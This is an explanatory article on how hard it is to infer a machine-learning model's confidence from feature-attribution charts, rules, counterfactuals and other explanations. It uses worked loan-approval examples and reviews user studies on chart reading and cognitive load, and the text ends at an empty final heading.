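# How much effort it takes to infer a model's confidence from its explanations

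## What does it mean to infer a model's confidence from its explanation?

Many machine-learning models compute a probability along with each answer, and this probability is the model's confidence. A model that screens loan applications may answer "approve" whether its confidence is 0.93 or 0.54. An explanation is an account, shown to a user, of why the model gave its answer. People sometimes see the explanation without the confidence, and then have to infer how sure the model was from the explanation alone.

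*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a loan officer who typically makes the final decision on a request and wants to know how the model reached its recommendation. The officer might see a bar chart in which green bars represent facts about the applicant that pushed the model towards approval, and purple bars represent facts that pushed it towards rejection. Longer bars represent stronger pushes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used a chart like this in a loan experiment with 288 people, but also displayed the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Without that information, the officer would have to infer from the bars whether the model favoured approval strongly or only slightly.

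### Confidence, correctness and trust

The officer might be asking how confident the model was, how likely its answer is to be right, or how far to trust it. Studies often mix up these three questions.

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) defines model confidence as the probability a model assigns to its predictions. A model has this confidence whether or not anyone sees it. Stated confidence is model confidence displayed on the screen, as a number or in words. Language models need a looser definition because they write text instead of picking a class. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a model as confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting one.

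Even for simple classifiers, the confidence scale varies between studies. Cau and Spano calculated confidence from entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, and their low-confidence cases scored between 9% and 43%. A model choosing between two classes always gives its choice a probability of at least 50%, so a score of 9% cannot be that probability.

Whether the model's answer is right depends on the loan. In Cau and Spano's main session, each participant judged eight loan applications, which the researchers had chosen to include more model errors than usual. The model was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones, so a participant who inferred its confidence perfectly and used that as a guide to correctness would have done worse as a result.

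*Why not both?* (2025), the journal version of Papantonis and Belle's paper, treats trust as a user's attitude, the expectation that the model will help them reach their goals under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the model's recommendation, and overreliance is accepting a wrong output. People can rely on a model they do not trust because they lack the background to decide for themselves, and they can agree with it by coincidence. How often users agree with a model is therefore weak evidence about their trust, and even weaker evidence about whether they could tell how confident the model was.

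### Calibration and discrimination

How useful a model's confidence is to the officer depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three models each screen 100 applications and each gets 75 right.

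| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% on all 100 | 75 of 100 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 60% on 50 | 45 of 50, 30 of 50 | Yes | 0.70 |
| C | 99% on 50, 95% on 50 | 45 of 50, 30 of 50 | No | 0.70 |

The last column gives AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Model B has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them and ties in 825, so the AUROC is (900 + 412.5) / 1,875 = 0.70.

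Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for any single application. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that reports 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time. Model C's confidence numbers are far too high, but their order is as informative as the order of model B's.

An AUROC of 0.70 is realistic but not very good. Yona and colleagues found that published values for language models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. If the officer accepts only model B's 90% answers, the error rate falls from 25% to 10%, but the officer also rejects 30 of the 75 right answers. In a simulation with the same 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that reducing the error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers.

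So an officer who inferred the model's confidence exactly from the bar chart would still have an estimate only as reliable as the model's own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which a model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers. High accuracy doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of fifteen language models, the most accurate model got 82.7% of questions right, but a different model had the best Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. *ConfidenceBench* treats that score as a measure of calibration, although better discrimination also improves it.

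### Kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. SHAP and LIME are common methods for computing these scores. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on cases similar to the one being explained.

A rule is an if–then statement, such as "if the credit history is clean and the loan is small, the model approves". Cau and Spano's rules came with figures for precision (how reliably the rule predicts the model's output) and coverage (the share of cases to which it applies). Example-based explanations show similar past applications and what the model predicted for them. A counterfactual shows a change that would alter the output. For example, a rejected applicant would have been approved if their income had been slightly higher.

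Language models can also explain their answers in text, either in a short justification written after answering or in a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text generated before the final answer. Recent models separate the trace from the answer with special markers, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the trace as a sequence of sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compare both kinds of text with feature attributions turned into sentences, and warn that the word "explanation" is used for things with different sources and uses. Any of them may be more or less faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, so a fluent paragraph can still be unfaithful.

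Each kind of explanation answers some questions but not others, and readers do not reliably notice when an answer is missing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time, about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit. They answered the same four questions about each, although no single explanation could settle all four. They mostly read the information they were given correctly, but when the information they needed was missing, they rarely concluded that it was missing and instead made up an assumption. For instance, seven of the nine took the features in the smallest counterfactual change to be the most important ones for the original score, which does not follow. Nine interviews cannot show how common this is, and none of the four questions concerned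 confidence. But an officer who concludes from one long green bar in a chart that the model is "very sure" may well be making the same kind of mistake.

### Simulation tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests of whether someone understands a model. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must find a change to the input that would change the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the second test easier to run at scale by showing participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output for it.

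An explanation can reveal the output that people are supposed to predict. A LIME display, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, which participants could simply read. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different cases from the ones they had seen explained. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted once more. The gain between the two rounds is the effect of the explanation. The researchers also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that nobody could score well by guessing the true label. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) instead withheld the model's decision during the test. Studies of reliance show the model's output because they measure what people do with it.

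Neither simulation test measures how well people infer a model's confidence. A person could predict "approve" correctly every time without knowing whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. To measure this inference, a researcher has to ask people to estimate the probability or to sort predictions into confident and uncertain ones. High scores on forward simulation are at best indirect evidence that people can do either.

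### How researchers measure effort

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention. *Distribution of Cognitive Load in Web Search* (2010) gives a common division of cognitive load measures into performance, subjective ratings and physiological signals.

Response time is the simplest measure of effort to collect. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites a study that timed how long people took to read and memorise an explanation. However, a quick answer may mean either that the chart was easy or that the reader gave up on it.

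The usual subjective measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate a task on mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which matter most to their idea of workload, and those choices weight the final score. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and found that many researchers skip the weighting or drop scales. Ratings may also differ from performance, since someone can do a hard task well but only with an unacceptable amount of effort. Hart saw no agreed "redline", a score above which workload counts as too high.

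A study's conclusion about effort can depend on which measure it reports. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding explanations to an optimisation task lowered people's ratings of mental demand and effort but did not significantly change the overall NASA-TLX score. Cau and Spano asked a single seven-point question about how difficult the task was, and also called the result cognitive load.

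Eye tracking is a way to estimate mental effort without asking people questions. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) recorded pupil diameter as a sign of mental effort, and the length of fixations and number of eye movements as signs of where attention went. It also used three of the NASA-TLX scales. Pupils widen with mental effort, but *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists emotion, room lighting, screen brightness, poor sleep and caffeine among the other things that affect them.

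Researchers can also raise the load and see how much accuracy people lose. Often they add a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, on the theory that a demanding main task leaves less capacity for it. This method is fragile. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) used it and found no difference in load between ways of presenting probability problems, and suggests matching the second task's difficulty to each person's ability. Accuracy also doesn't always fall as load rises. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), people did four tasks at once under increasing load. Their accuracy at tracking a target dropped by about one standard deviation between moderate and high load, but their accuracy on a communications task improved with each increase in load.

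### Two kinds of expertise

Technical expertise is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work, while subject knowledge is knowledge of the field in which the model makes its predictions. A loan officer may know a great deal about lending but nothing about SHAP. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected subject knowledge to affect how people group information, so that a clinician sees one family of disorders where a layperson sees a list, but subject knowledge doesn't teach people to read a plot. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and one participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me". Hase and Bansal recruited only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. Their results are therefore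 weak evidence about people without that background.

### The claim

Papantonis and Belle wrote in 2023 that inferring a model's prediction and uncertainty from explanations alone "requires substantial technical expertise" and induces "a very high cognitive load", and concluded that the strategy is inefficient in practice. This claim appears in their introduction and cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues; it is not a result of their own experiment. The 2025 journal version repeats it without the word "very".

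The softer wording is easier to defend, but without a redline neither adjective corresponds to a score. Researchers can test whether people who must infer the confidence work harder than people who can read it off the screen, and how accurate they are. Testing the part of the claim about expertise also requires comparing people with and without technical training. Papantonis and Belle could not make this comparison because they did not record their participants' experience with AI. The claim also groups inferring the prediction with inferring its uncertainty, and these may differ a good deal in difficulty. The officer may be able to guess "approve" from the colour of the longest bars without being able to tell whether the model's confidence was 0.54 or 0.93.

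## What does an explanation reveal about confidence, and what steps recover it?

Even with a calculator and plenty of time, the loan officer can work out the model's confidence only if the explanation contains enough information. Some explanations contain everything needed to compute the exact probability. Others are equally consistent with low confidence and near certainty, so even an expert could not tell which the model has.

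### Adding up the bars

The easiest case is an additive feature attribution, a bar chart whose bars sum to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call this property "local accuracy". For a model that chooses between two classes, the output is often the log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection. The formula is

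log-odds = base value + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution n

and the logistic function turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The base value is the model's average output, which is the best guess without any facts about this applicant. Each bar shows one contribution, and bars that push towards rejection are negative. Suppose the base value is −1.0 and the chart has four bars.

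| Step | Running total (log-odds) | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Base value, −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Income, +1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Credit history, +0.9 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Size of loan, −0.5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Time in current job, −0.4 | 0.8 | 69% |

The total is 0.8 (the last three bars happen to cancel out), so the model's confidence in approval is 69%. If the total had been −0.8, the model would have rejected the applicant with the same confidence.

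How much a bar changes the probability depends on the starting probability as well as the bar's length. The income bar is twice as long as the credit history bar but raises the probability by more than twice as much, 42 points compared with 16. A bar of +0.9 raises a probability of 50% to 71%, but one of 95% only to 98%. An officer who judges confidence by length alone will therefore misjudge it even when every bar is visible.

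Omitting values causes larger errors. An officer who sees only the three longest bars and no base value gets 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 2.2, or 90%. Including the fourth bar lowers this to 86%, so most of the error comes from the missing base value. Without it, the officer in effect starts from 50% instead of the model's 27%.

The standard SHAP chart avoids both problems. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the base value and ends at the model's output for the case, so the officer doesn't have to add anything. When there are too many features for the default ten rows, the software merges the smallest ones into a single bar, according to an older version of the documentation, which leaves the total unchanged.

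The officer also has to know whether a chart shows log-odds or probabilities. SHAP uses log-odds by default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular library for models made of many decision trees. But *Leveraging explainable AI for gut microbiome-based colorectal cancer classification* has waterfall plots in probabilities, where the base value of 0.53 plus the bars equals the predicted probability of cancer. A total of 0.8 means 69% on a log-odds chart and 80% on a probability chart. A base value of −1.0 must be in log-odds, since a probability can't be negative, but 0.53 could be either. SHAP's decision plot has an option to convert log-odds to probabilities, so the officer doesn't have to apply the logistic function.

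With three or more classes, even a complete chart may not be enough to recover the model's confidence. The model usually computes a score for each class and converts all the scores into probabilities together, but a chart normally explains only one of those scores. If the winning class scores 2.0 and the other two score 1.0 and 0, the winning class has a probability of 67%. If the other two both score −1.0, its probability is 91%. The chart for the winning class could be identical in both cases.

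*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several additive methods besides SHAP, which also distribute a known total among the features. They include Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all designed for neural networks. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the bars add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a reference case, so the reader also needs the reference output. Generalised additive models are simpler still. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues) describes them as sums of one term per feature, so the bars are the model's own terms and need no separate explanation method.

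Attribution methods often disagree about which features matter. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a model approved a loan, but matters much less for recovering confidence. They give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit when the reference case is (0, 0), but gives the second feature all of it when the reference case is (1, 0). The total is 1 in both cases. A reader can recover the same confidence from any additive method that explains the same output, provided they have the matching base value and all the bars.

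### Why percentages lose the confidence

Some charts show each bar as a share of the bars' combined length, which makes comparison easier. In the loan example the combined length is 3.6, so the chart would show income at +50%, credit history at +25%, size of loan at −14% and time in job at −11%.

Multiplying the base value and every contribution by four changes the base to −4.0, the bars to +7.2, +3.6, −2.0 and −1.6, and the total to 3.2. The model's confidence rises from 69% to 96%, but the percentages in the chart stay the same. Dividing the original values by four gives a total of 0.2, or 55% confidence, and the same chart. The officer can see that income mattered twice as much as credit history but cannot tell whether the model was nearly certain or nearly undecided.

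If the base value is hidden, readers can't even be sure of the decision. If the original bars started from −2.0, the total would be −0.2 and the model would reject the applicant. A chart that stretches its longest bar to fill the screen, with no numbers on the axis, hides the actual size of the contributions, just as a chart in percentages does.

Confidence also can't be recovered when an explanation drops the signs. A chart of "feature importance" might show lengths of 1.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 without directions. Starting from −1.0, the total could be anywhere from −4.6 to 2.6, which means a probability anywhere from 1% to 93%. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey's proposed reporting checklist asks researchers to state whether they normalised or clipped the displayed values or removed their signs, and which output and reference case they used.

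### Other kinds of explanation

Multiplying a model's log-odds by four is also a useful way to test explanations without bars. It changes the model's confidence but none of its decisions, because the total keeps its sign. Any explanation that depends only on the decisions therefore stays the same, so a reader cannot recover the confidence from it.

| Explanation | What the reader can use | What it reveals about confidence |
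|---|---|---|
| Additive chart with base value and all bars | The total | The exact probability, for two classes |
| Bars as percentages | Relative lengths | Nothing reliable |
| Saliency map | The overall strength of the map | A weak cue, and only by comparison with other maps |
| Decision tree | The class mix at the leaf | The exact probability, if the tree is the model |
| Rule | Precision | Nothing reliable |
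| Counterfactual | Distance to the changed case | A rough guide |
| Similar examples | Agreement among neighbours | The exact probability for some models, a rough guide for others |

A saliency map colours each pixel or word by how much a small change to it would change the model's output. These values are slopes, and they don't add up to the output. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value makes them add up only if the model is linear.

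The size of the slopes can still be a clue. If the map shows slopes of the probability of approval, p, each one equals the slope of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so, other things equal, a confident prediction has a much fainter map. An officer used to bar charts would expect the opposite. If the map uses the log-odds instead, the factor disappears, and in a linear model the slopes are the same for every applicant.

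Privacy research gives some evidence that this clue exists in practice. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied attackers who try to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They noted that a service might release only a label and an explanation, as in the officer's case. Their attack measured how much the attribution values varied across features. High variance suggested that the case was close to the decision boundary, the line between approval and rejection, where predictions are uncertain. *DeepLeak* (2026) explains why confident predictions show the opposite pattern. When a model is confident, small changes to the input do not move its output, so the attributions are low and vary little.

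However, the attackers were trying to identify training records, so their success is only indirect evidence about confidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation generally leaked less than raw slopes. The attackers also had a computer compare exact values with a threshold. A person looking at a single map has no threshold, and if the software rescales every map to the same range of colours, it removes the clue. Some maps barely depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment with guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map, in which replacing a network's learned weights with random ones produced similar-looking pictures.

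**Decision trees.** A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above €40,000, and each route through it ends at a leaf. The officer follows the applicant's answers to a leaf and reads the mix of training cases there. If 40 of the 50 past applicants at that leaf were in the "approve" class, a standard tree gives "approve" a probability of 80%. The officer doesn't need addition or a logistic function, but the display has to include the counts, because a leaf labelled only "approve" gives the decision without the confidence.

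Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same probability. An applicant who earns €40,100 gets the same confidence as one who earns €90,000 if both end up there, so the officer should not treat narrowly passing a question as a sign of doubt. The counts also show how reliable the percentage is. Both 4 cases out of 5 and 400 out of 500 give 80%, but the first estimate is much less reliable.

A rule's precision is easy to mistake for a confidence score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calculates precision from the model's labels alone, so a precision of 95% means that the model approves 95% of the applicants who fit the rule. It might approve each of them with 51% confidence or with 99%. Precision therefore fails the multiplication test. Cau and Spano's participants could not have worked out from the figures that accompanied the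 rules how confident the model was about a particular loan.

**Counterfactuals.** If a small drop in income would have turned an approval into a rejection, it seems natural to conclude that the model was unsure. In the privacy literature, *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) similarly treats the model as more certain about points farther from the decision boundary.

But counterfactuals fail the multiplication test too. Suppose each €1,000 of income adds 0.2 to the log-odds, and the applicant's total log-odds are 0.8. The applicant would lose the approval if their income fell by just over €4,000. Multiplying the whole model by four raises these figures to 0.8 and 3.2, so the boundary is still €4,000 away. The counterfactual is the same, but the confidence rises from 69% to 96%. To convert distance into confidence, the officer needs to know how much each €1,000 changes the log-odds.

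If that speed has a known limit, a close counterfactual can rule out high confidence. Suppose the officer knows that a €1,000 change in income never changes the log-odds by more than 0.5. If lowering the applicant's income by €1,000 leads to a rejection, the original log-odds were at most 0.5, so the confidence was at most 62%. But a distant counterfactual cannot rule out low confidence. If the rejection comes only after lowering income by €10,000, the confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, because the log-odds may have been barely above zero all the way.

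In practice the officer may have no such limit. Günther and colleagues point out that software finds counterfactuals with heuristic searches that may miss the nearest one, so a distant counterfactual doesn't rule out a closer one. They also show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose prediction changes again just beyond the counterfactual. In such a model, an applicant approved with high confidence may still have a very close counterfactual, because it may lie in an isolated pocket of rejections. Distances across different features are even harder to compare, because there is no fixed rate for converting euros of income into years of employment.

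**Similar examples.** A nearest-neighbour classifier calculates its probability entirely from the most similar training cases. In the simplest version, the probability of approval is the share of those cases that were approved, so four approvals among five neighbours give 80%. The officer only needs to count, as long as the display includes all five neighbours and not just those that support the answer.

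For other models, agreement is a rough guide to confidence. The officer might see that five similar applicants were all approved, even though the model was only 55% confident in each approval. The software may also measure similarity differently from the model. Two applicants who match on most features can differ widely on the one feature that drives the prediction.

### When the explanation only approximates the model

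All the calculations so far assume that the explanation matches the model, but many explanations come from a simpler substitute. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) explained a neural network to people using either a decision tree or the weights from a logistic regression. With the weights, a reader multiplies each feature's value by its factor and adds up the results. Even if the reader does this perfectly, the result is the regression's answer, which may differ from the network's. A substitute tree has the same problem. If it learned from the network's labels, a leaf with 80% approvals means that the network approves 80% of the cases at that leaf, not that the network is 80% sure about the case being explained.

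LIME also substitutes a simpler model, a linear one, for the original. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual settings, the linear model's output is not guaranteed to match the original model's, even for the case being explained.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measured how far the output implied by an explanation can be from the model's output. In one example, a random forest used ten features to predict whether a person often consumed caffeine, and its output for one person was 0.72. They limited each explanation to four features and generated it 50 times. The SHAP explanation came to 0.67 because it omitted the contributions of the other six features. The LIME explanation was off by about 0.22 on average, an error that could turn 0.72 into 0.50 or 0.94. They warn that the label implied by an explanation can also differ from the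 model's label.

This single case was chosen as an illustration, so its figures are not typical error rates. But it shows that local fidelity, the usual quality score for explanations, can mislead someone who wants to know the model's confidence. Local fidelity measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's labels on nearby cases. LIME scored 0.76 and SHAP only 0.38, although SHAP came much closer to the model's output for the person in question. A substitute equal to the model multiplied by four, for example, would match every label but get the confidence badly wrong.

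SHAP values are often approximations too, because the exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Amparore and colleagues found that the general-purpose version of SHAP switches to sampling when there are more than about eleven features, and that repeated runs can then rank different features as most important. But the method still forces the base value and the full set of bars to add up to the model's output, so sampling errors move credit between bars without changing the total. If the chart shows only the top few bars, both the choice of bars and their sum can change from run to run.

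An error matters more when the total is near zero. An error of 0.5 in the log-odds can turn a true confidence of 69% into anything from 57% to 79%, but at 96% the range is only 94% to 98%. Approximations therefore distort moderately confident predictions most, and if the true total is below 0.5, the same error can reverse the answer. The officer usually can't detect the error from the explanation alone, which is one reason some experiments vary how correct explanations are.

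### What the recovered score leaves out

Even an exact calculation of the model's confidence cannot show whether that confidence is calibrated. The original loan model and the version multiplied by four approve the same applicants, and both charts add up correctly, but in the example the first model has 69% confidence and the second has 96%. If about 69% of such approvals turn out to be right, the first model is well calibrated for these cases and the second is badly overconfident. The lender can tell which model is better calibrated only by comparing many past predictions with what happened.

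The bars are also calculated as if the facts about the applicant were certain. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, point out that attribution methods assume reliable input values, although real measurements contain errors. If uncertainty about the applicant's income means its contribution could be anywhere from +0.8 to +2.8, the total could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, and the probability of approval from 45% to 86%. An ordinary chart would show a single income bar of +1.8, from which a reader would calculate a probability of 69%. Wang and colleagues tested charts that show this uncertainty on the bars, but most explanations omit it.

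A third gap arises when an applicant is unlike any in the training data. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average income is €40,000 and each extra €1,000 adds 0.09 to the log-odds. An income of €60,000 then contributes +1.8, as in the example. If someone types €600,000 by mistake, the contribution becomes +50.4 and the model's confidence rises to almost 100%. The officer sees a very long green bar, which doesn't show that the training data probably contained no applicant like this.

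Decision trees hide the problem in another way, because every applicant ends up at some leaf, however unusual their details. Similar examples are a partial exception. If an officer looks at the five nearest past applicants and finds that none earned more than €90,000, the officer has good reason to be suspicious, even if all five were approved. The officer would miss this warning by counting approvals without comparing the applicants' details.

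## How much expertise does reading an explanation take?

The loan officer can work out the model's confidence from a complete bar chart with only addition and one conversion, but first has to know what the numbers on the bars mean. Papantonis and Belle based their claim about technical expertise on *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues. Its participants were data scientists, who should find such charts easier to read than a loan officer would.

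### What data scientists missed

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of these problems into a task. The data came from the 1994 US census, and a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one problem, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions then spiked at exactly 38.

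Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with a printed tutorial. Six had charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), in which the bars show the model's own terms, and five had SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which they could have done without any chart. Only four noticed the spike at 38, and only one noticed that the data had three names for the same kind of federal job.

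The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Some participants struggled even to read values off a chart, which is easier than finding faults in data. Many did not notice that different charts used different scales, so they misjudged how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. SHAP's force plot lays the bars end to end along a line, and one participant asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Another said they did not fully understand SHAP values, but assumed the software's designers had a good reason for using log-odds.

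### The survey of 197 practitioners

The researchers then ran a survey with the same data and models. All 197 participants had some experience of machine learning, and the survey took them about 44 minutes on average. To test whether participants could read the charts, the researchers asked them four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature was the third most important. Participants also had to describe in their own words what each axis represented. Every chart had a score axis, labelled "Score" or "Shap value". In a chart of a single prediction, these scores are the contributions that the officer would have to add up.

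| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature's effect | Chart of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People in the last group often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. An officer who made this mistake would read the +1.8 on the income bar as the model's output and not add the other bars. However, describing an axis is harder than using it. Someone may add up the bars correctly without being able to define a SHAP value, and people who just repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote.

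Participants with GAM charts answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly than those with SHAP charts. They also felt surer of their understanding and reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX. The two models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%), but different software drew the charts, so the advantage could come from the type of model or from better drawing. Details of a chart's design may well matter. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied how features such as the number of kinks in a GAM curve affect perceived cognitive load.

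About half the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This did not significantly change reading accuracy or workload, which is unsurprising because changing a bar's label doesn't make it harder to find the third-longest bar. But participants also found the rearranged explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, and those who saw them were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the software. They rated the model itself as less reasonable, but not as less ready for use. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

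Rearranging the names doesn't change the sum of the bars, so a reader could still infer the model's confidence correctly from one of these nonsensical charts. The condition tested whether people check an explanation against what they know about the world, which is a different skill from inferring confidence.

Kaur and colleagues used regression to test whether participants' backgrounds predicted how well they read the charts, as measured by their scores on the four multiple-choice questions. People scored higher if they had used machine learning for longer or if it was a bigger part of their daily work. Time in their current job, familiarity with the census data and familiarity with GAMs or SHAP did not significantly predict scores. Together, the background measures accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores (adjusted R² = 0.27). The analysis was exploratory, and participants reported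 their own experience.

### Does the study support the claim?

None of the questions that Kaur and colleagues describe in their paper asked participants to work out a hidden prediction or the model's confidence, though the full list is in a supplement. They use "confidence" to mean how sure participants were of their own understanding, or how reasonable participants found the explanations and the model. Papantonis and Belle therefore cited a study of chart reading to support a claim about a different task.

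The study indirectly supports the part of the claim about expertise. More than half of these practitioners showed no understanding of the scores, and a reader who doesn't know what the scores are is unlikely to add them up and convert the total correctly. This suggests that ordinary experience of machine learning is not enough, but it doesn't show that technical expertise is required, as the claim says. The survey could not test that because it excluded people with no machine learning experience. Lay users in other experiments have passed simulation questions after brief training, which is a reason to doubt that a technical background is always necessary.

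The evidence on cognitive load is weaker. Participants filled in NASA-TLX once, at the end of the survey, so their ratings also covered writing long answers and deciding whether the model was ready for use. The study also didn't compare people who were shown the model's confidence with people who had to infer it. The results show that SHAP charts took more work to read than GAM charts, but not that inferring confidence from either imposes a "very high" load.

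### Lay readers and missing information

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the readers that Kaur and colleagues left out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, of whom 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four explanations of models that predicted whether a person's risk of a disease was high or low. One was the full model, shown as a decision tree or as the equation and weights of a logistic regression. The others were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, and a counterfactual.

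For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them true or false, and the table gives participants' accuracy on that statement.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Full model | 50% |

Random guessing would get 33%, so lay readers could learn a good deal from a suitable picture. They did worst with the full model, even though for the logistic regression it was the only one of the four explanations with everything needed to calculate the exact probability.

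Participants did much worse on statements that could not be judged from the explanation. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals. The importance chart, for example, showed how much the model relied on each feature overall, but not whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Participants still tended to use it to judge whether raising someone's body-mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk.

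Xuan and colleagues conclude that the most understandable explanations are also the most misleading. People understood the importance chart and the map best, and over-interpreted both more often than the counterfactual. But in the researchers' regression, people did not over-interpret either one significantly more than the full model, which they found hard to understand. So it isn't clear that ease of reading causes the over-interpretation. Participants who read the explanations well, answering more of the first kind of question correctly, were not significantly better at noticing when information was missing.

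They were also overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average certainty was 72 for statements the explanations gave enough information to judge and 67 for the others, a small drop given how much their accuracy fell. For the importance chart and the full model, people who drew an unfounded conclusion were significantly more certain than people who correctly said they could not tell.

None of the statements were about the model's confidence, but a loan officer could likewise read every bar of a percentage chart correctly and not notice that the chart doesn't show the model's confidence.

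Participants' backgrounds made a modest difference in this study. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 2.74 correct answers out of 4 on the statements that the explanations settled, compared with 2.46 for everyone else, but they were not significantly better at spotting missing information. More educated participants did better at both. Self-rated knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference, but only seven of the 200 participants rated theirs as high as "moderate", so the study provides little evidence about technical experts. People who scored higher on a test of graph literacy did slightly worse on the statements that the explanations settled (a correlation of −0.20). This result is odd enough to warrant caution about the other small effects too.

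### How much does technical experience help?

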